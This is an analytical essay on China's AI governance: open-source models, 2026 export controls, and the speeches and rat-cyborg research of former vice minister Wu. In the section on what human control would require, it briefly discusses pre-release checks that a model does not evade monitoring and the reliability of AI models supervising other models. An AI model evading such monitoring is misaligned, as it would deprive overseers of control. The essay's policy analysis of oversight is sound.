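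By 2026 China had become a leading supplier of open models and had more to lose. On the day of Xi's speech, the Beijing company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. Ng and Chan report that Moonshot called Kimi K3 the world's largest open-source model. Xi urged countries to encourage open source and called AI a "rare, historic opportunity".

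Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's collection, gives two reasons why Chinese companies may find it hard to keep releasing open models. Frontier models are becoming so expensive that firms will want to charge for them, and more capable models are riskier to publish. Schaefer also sees why China's leadership is reluctant to stop: while cheap American open models are scarce, China has a chance to make much of the world dependent on its technology. On this view, open source widens access to AI and also increases China's power over the countries that adopt its models.

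### What human control would require

Almost any government can agree that AI should remain under human control, partly because the phrase doesn't specify who must do what. Wu said only that "we" should ensure this, whereas the Initiative assigns the duty to research and development organisations. The Initiative says they should also make AI more explainable and predictable, improve the accuracy of their data, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace.

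Taken strictly, the principle would require a developer to show before release that people could stop and correct a model and that the model did not evade monitoring. Someone other than the developer would need to check this, and the developer would have to hold the model back if it could not show it. Neither Wu's reported words nor the Initiative goes this far. The proposed testing system comes closest, because it implies that riskier AI should face stricter tests, but China did not specify the risk levels, who would do the testing or what would happen to a model that failed.

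China later made a more definite commitment when it agreed with the United States to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions. That commitment covers a specific kind of decision and rules out leaving it to a machine.

Wu's call to use AI tools to counter AI risks has a similar gap. Such tools could help people monitor more activity than they could read themselves, for instance by flagging malicious code. But if one model supervises another, somebody has to establish that the supervisor is reliable, and the Initiative doesn't address this.

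Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, explains in DigiChina's collection that "controllability" (可控) is a constant theme of Chinese AI policy but can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A Western listener at Bletchley might have taken Wu to mean that an advanced model must not escape its operators. The Chinese government could have meant that, but the phrase alone does not establish it.

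Xi was more specific in his 2026 speech in Shanghai, where he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Arcesati says the speech contained Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" (失控) as a risk of AI in particular. But she thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's concern with alignment. In an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal, human control had a broader meaning that included preserving human judgement and power.

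Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group reads the speech as a real, if modest, change. Lu argues that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and took more interest as the models neared the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the change is opportunistic. In Lu's view, China's requirements for the underlying models were still modest at the time, and it focused mainly on applications.

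Human control also conflicts with open source, and Wu's reported remarks do not address this. A developer cannot monitor, trace or switch off copies of a model that strangers run on their own machines. One could reconcile the two by testing models before release and publishing only those that pass. Schaefer expects China to move in roughly this direction, with more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

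### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed to restrict exports of its AI technology. The Ministry of Commerce and Wu's former ministry announced the plan jointly in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). The plan would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment, but exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies from the first day.

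The draft controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wanted to open-source a restricted technology for the first time would still need a licence, but the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that it would be automatic, so that firms could in practice export as soon as they filed. Deploying a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but selling access to it through a website or app would not.

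The first registrations went quickly. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of the country's best-known AI developers, had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

Some technologies would be banned from export entirely, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. Presumably nobody could open-source these either.

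China has mostly kept to the position Wu presented on open source. But even an automatic licence gives officials a way to refuse later, and they have considered doing so. In July, Reuters reported that the authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne.

The draft is harder to reconcile with the Initiative's opposition to unilateral measures and exclusive groups. China drew up these controls alone and justifies them on national security grounds. The spokesperson also promised to make exports easier for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China created.

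The official defence is that the controls are narrow and aimed at no particular country, that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and that other major economies have controls too. Not singling out a country is a real difference from the American chip rules, which apply to China by name. Analysts quoted by Global Times call the revision routine for a country that used to import technology and now also exports it. These arguments are reasonable, but Washington has long defended its own controls in much the same way, as narrow and necessary for security.

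In July, Arcesati had been unsure whether any restrictions would come from worry about dangerous AI or from fear of losing know-how. The draft suggests both motives. The ban on exporting malware generators is clearly a safety measure, but the same announcement covers methods for making solar panels, and the analysts in Global Times say one purpose is to stop core technologies from leaving the country.

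In 2026, the spokesperson justified the AI controls, which were meant to keep some AI technology in China, as a way to ensure that AI always remains under human control, using the Initiative's exact Chinese wording. Wu had used the same phrase at Bletchley in a speech that asked for AI technology to be made public.

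## Wu's own account of AI's future and its dangers

Wu's Bletchley speech followed a government text so closely that it is a poor guide to Wu's personal views on AI. Wu's research at Zhejiang University and two other speeches from Wu's years at the ministry are more useful, although the speeches also contain plenty of official language.

### Rats in a maze

Cyborg intelligence is based on the fact that brains and computers are good at different things. A rat moves easily over rough ground and finds its way by smell, touch and sight, but it wanders back to places it has already searched. A computer keeps a perfect record of where it has been and can calculate the shortest route. Researchers connect animal and computer through the nervous system and hope the pair will do better than either alone.

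Yu, Pan and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligence-Augmented Rat Cyborgs in Maze Solving*, tried this with six rats. Wu was the last author, usually a senior scientist in the group. Each rat had three pairs of electrodes in its brain. One pair was in a reward pathway, where a pulse of current raises dopamine and acts as a reward. The other two were in the areas that process touch from the whiskers, one on each side of the brain, where a pulse makes the rat feel as if its whiskers have brushed against something. The rats had already learned to turn left or right when they felt the matching pulse. A computer sent commands over Bluetooth to a stimulator on each rat's back.

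The maze was a wooden grid of ten by ten cells with movable walls, which the researchers arranged in 14 layouts. Each rat first solved all 14 alone, running from one corner to the opposite one for water and a burst of reward pulses, and then solved them again with the computer's help. A camera followed the rat, and the computer identified dead ends and loops from what the rat had explored so far. The computer intervened only to keep the rat out of a dead end, lead it out of a loop, or bring it to a passage it had to take to reach the goal.

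A person watched the computer's guidance on a screen and passed it on as commands. Yu and colleagues argue that this person added no intelligence, because the computer did all the route-finding. That seems mostly fair, though the person could still have used some judgement about timing.

The rats did much better with help. On average, the six rats' steps per maze fell from about 116 to 71, the number of different cells they visited fell from 60 to 52, and their time fell by nearly half. Having seen the layouts before could have explained some of this, so the researchers waited at least four days between the two runs and gave the rats other mazes in the meantime. They also had two of the rats solve five new mazes with help first and then alone, and those rats still did better with help. Reversing the order is a good check, though two rats is a small sample.

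It is less clear how much the rats added to the computer. A maze-solving program working alone needed about 78 steps, not significantly different from the aided rats, though it visited more cells (about 60). Yu and colleagues suggest using rat cyborgs for search and rescue. There the rat would mainly contribute its body, which a flat wooden maze hardly tests.

Later that year, Wu was first author of *Maze learning by a hybrid brain-computer system* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2016), a study in which a learning algorithm replaced the human operator. The algorithm stimulated only the rat's reward pathway. It built up a map of the maze and gave stronger pulses as the rat got closer to the exit. These rats learned the route by the third attempt on average, while rats without stimulation took until the sixth. In another version, a camera on the rat's head recognised signs marking the correct turns,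 and the rats did about equally well when a mask blocked their eyes and whiskers.

Wu and colleagues admit that the reward pulses alone might speed up learning, regardless of what the computer calculates. Ruling this out would have required another group of rats that received the same pulses regardless of their behavior. They still anticipated uses in people, including rehabilitation after brain damage and support for soldiers and astronauts. Neither paper's discussion covers the risks of human use, although both experiments used brain pulses to influence where an animal went.

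### The predictions of June 2023

On 9 June 2023, seven months into his job at the ministry, Wu gave a keynote speech at the Beijing Zhiyuan Conference, an annual meeting run by a research institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A reporter from the Chinese business newspaper National Business Daily summarised the speech, and CSIS, an American think tank, published the summary in Chinese and English as *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*.

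Wu predicted that AI would move towards integration with the brain, which would strengthen people's perception and thinking (and, in the Chinese version only, their aesthetic sense). People and machines would live side by side, and a world made up of people and physical things would gain two more parts, intelligent machines and virtual information. The Chinese term for this, 四元空间, means only a space with four components, though the English translation calls it a "four-dimensional space".

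Wu expected AI in this setting to combine the perception, learning and reasoning of living things with the storage and computing power of machines, and to keep producing new forms such as "superintelligence and fusion intelligence". In writing on AI safety, "superintelligence" usually means a system that far exceeds people at nearly everything and that they might be unable to stop. Wu seems to have meant something closer to the rat cyborg, an intelligence greater than a brain or a machine alone because it joins the two.

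The tone was also more cheerful than the translation suggests. In CSIS's translation, the new forms will create value "but also become increasingly disruptive", which could be read as a warning. The Chinese has no "but" and presents the growing value and the growing disruption as two signs of how important the technology is.

Wu said that ChatGPT had hastened the arrival of general AI, meaning AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work, and was leading a new industrial revolution. One reason Wu gave was that it brought together the three main schools of AI research, which Chinese textbooks usually list as symbolic logic, neural networks, and learning through interaction with an environment. This was overstated, because ChatGPT is a neural network that its developers refined with human feedback, and it owes little to the logic school.

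The rest of Wu's account was mostly about economics. Wu expected mixed teams of people and machines to disrupt intellectual work such as content production, and new business models to change search and advertising. Wu also said that those with an advantage in computing power, algorithms and data might gain command of future development. The American chip controls, then eight months old, targeted computing power, but the newspaper does not report Wu mentioning them.

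The only references to danger in the published summary are a closing mention of the "opportunities and challenges" of general AI and a call for international cooperation. The subject was open for discussion at the conference, which held a forum on AI safety and alignment the next day, with Sam Altman of OpenAI among the speakers.

### Dangers and remedies in March 2024

Wu discussed the future of AI again on 24 March 2024 at the China Development Forum, less than three weeks before he left the ministry. The government uses this yearly event in Beijing to present its policies to foreign companies and scholars. The China Development Research Foundation (2024) published a long Chinese summary in *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会*. Much of the summary is about growth, but one of its four points on where AI was heading is about risk.

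Wu first warned that generative models can cheaply produce false accounts of people and events. Wu was also concerned that once fakes are common, people trust true information less, and the resulting confusion disturbs social life. Wu then turned to misuse, leaks of private data, and harm from ordinary use, such as distorted values and emotional dependence on AI products. Finally, Wu said that AI might surpass people in some fields and that this would threaten humanity's common interests.

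The last of these is the closest Wu came to the concerns of the Bletchley summit, but it is a single sentence and doesn't explain how the threat would arise. AI had surpassed people in some fields, such as chess, long before 2024 without threatening their common interests. An explanation would need to specify which abilities matter and how people would lose control of a system that had them. Wu may have given one on the day, but the summary goes straight to how people can live with AI while keeping it safe and controllable.

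Wu's proposals came under four headings:

- **Innovation.** China should aim for original breakthroughs, explore several routes to general AI and turn the results into new industries.
- **The humanities.** Developers should bring humanistic ideas into the whole process of innovation, so that products suit people's values, tastes, emotions and habits of thought.
- **Safety.** Countries should keep AI under human control, protect data and privacy, improve the ethical rules for research, and build governance that is tolerant of new technology but careful.
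- **Cooperation.** Countries should develop technology together, use AI against problems such as climate change and poverty, and negotiate new international rules.

These fit the dangers rather loosely. The summary proposes nothing specific against false content, such as a duty to label AI-generated material. The closest it comes to a remedy for emotional dependence is the advice on the humanities, which could backfire, since people presumably become dependent more easily on a chatbot that suits their emotions and habits. For AI that surpasses people, the answer is human control, which RTHK had put in its headline about Wu's speech at Bletchley. But the 2024 summary leaves out the testing by risk level that Wu had called for there, which would be a more practical safeguard. And the first heading is for faster progress towards the general AI that the third is supposed to keep safe. Many governments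 hold both aims, but Wu is not reported to have said which should give way if they conflict.

### Whether Wu became more worried

The two speeches are only weak evidence that Wu changed his mind about AI, because neither text is a transcript. He was reported as looking forward to superintelligence in June 2023, and as describing AI that outdid people as a threat nine months later. The first report is a selection by a business reporter, who predictably covered advertising more than risk and may have left out whatever Wu said about danger. The second is the organisers' account of a session with "governance" in its title, where a vice minister could hardly have avoided discussing risk.

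Wu had raised concerns earlier, as president of Zhejiang University. *A Deepened Strategic Layout of Digital Governance in an Interactive Quaternion Society* (Wu, 2020) describes the same world of people, physical things, intelligent machines and virtual information. According to the abstract, Wu thought this mixture would make governing far more complex and called for an urgent rethink of bioethics, technological risks and the law. Wu also proposed better ways to prevent risks and an international mechanism to coordinate digital governance. Wu was therefore writing about both the promise and the risks three years before the Zhiyuan speech, so the difference between the two summaries probably reflects the occasions more than a change in Wu's views.

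### Separating Wu from the ministry

Of the ideas in the speeches, the four-part world is the most likely to be Wu's own. It appears in 2020, 2023 and 2024, in nearly the same words in the last two, and it fits a career spent connecting brains to computers. It fit more closely in 2023, when Wu talked about joining brains and computers directly. In the 2024 summary, people and machines only coexist, and brain science is one of several fields that AI will help.

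Wu shared even this idea with others. Pan Yunhe, an earlier president of Zhejiang University, had described a world of three parts (people, the physical world and cyberspace) in 2016. Wu's version adds intelligent machines. The State Council's 2017 AI plan also made hybrid human–machine intelligence a research priority. A minister with no background in the field could have found support in official documents for much of what Wu described, though probably not for the prediction about superintelligence.

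Much more of the 2024 speech was plainly government policy. Wu's description of the future economy as data-driven, based on human–machine collaboration, cross-industry and shared by all is a formula from the 2017 plan. The "AI+" campaign to spread AI through the economy had been in the premier's annual report earlier that month. The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative also contains several of the remedies, including putting people first, AI for good, action on climate change and biodiversity, and governance based on broad consensus.

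Wu also spoke for the government when crediting China with helping to bring about the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted three days before the speech. The United States led work on the resolution, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors.

It is harder to tell whether the list of dangers was Wu's own. Chinese regulations already covered false content and privacy. Emotional dependence looks more like a personal concern, but the 2023 rules on generative AI, which Wu's ministry co-signed, already required companies to keep children from relying too much on their services. Wu extended that concern to users in general and to their feelings. The warning about AI surpassing people is the most likely to have come from Wu, because the Initiative contains no equivalent. By March 2024, however, officials in many countries were saying similar things, and a speechwriter could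 have taken it from any of them.

Dated sources record very few public remarks by Wu about AI since the move to the academy in April 2024. The reported remarks are mostly about the institution. At a 2024 study session for its 75th anniversary, for example, Wu urged staff to learn from the academy's history and do more to make China strong in science, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中国科学院举行建院75周年专题学习活动*. The June 2026 session on brain–computer interfaces may have been an exception, but the academy's newspaper left out Wu's remarks.
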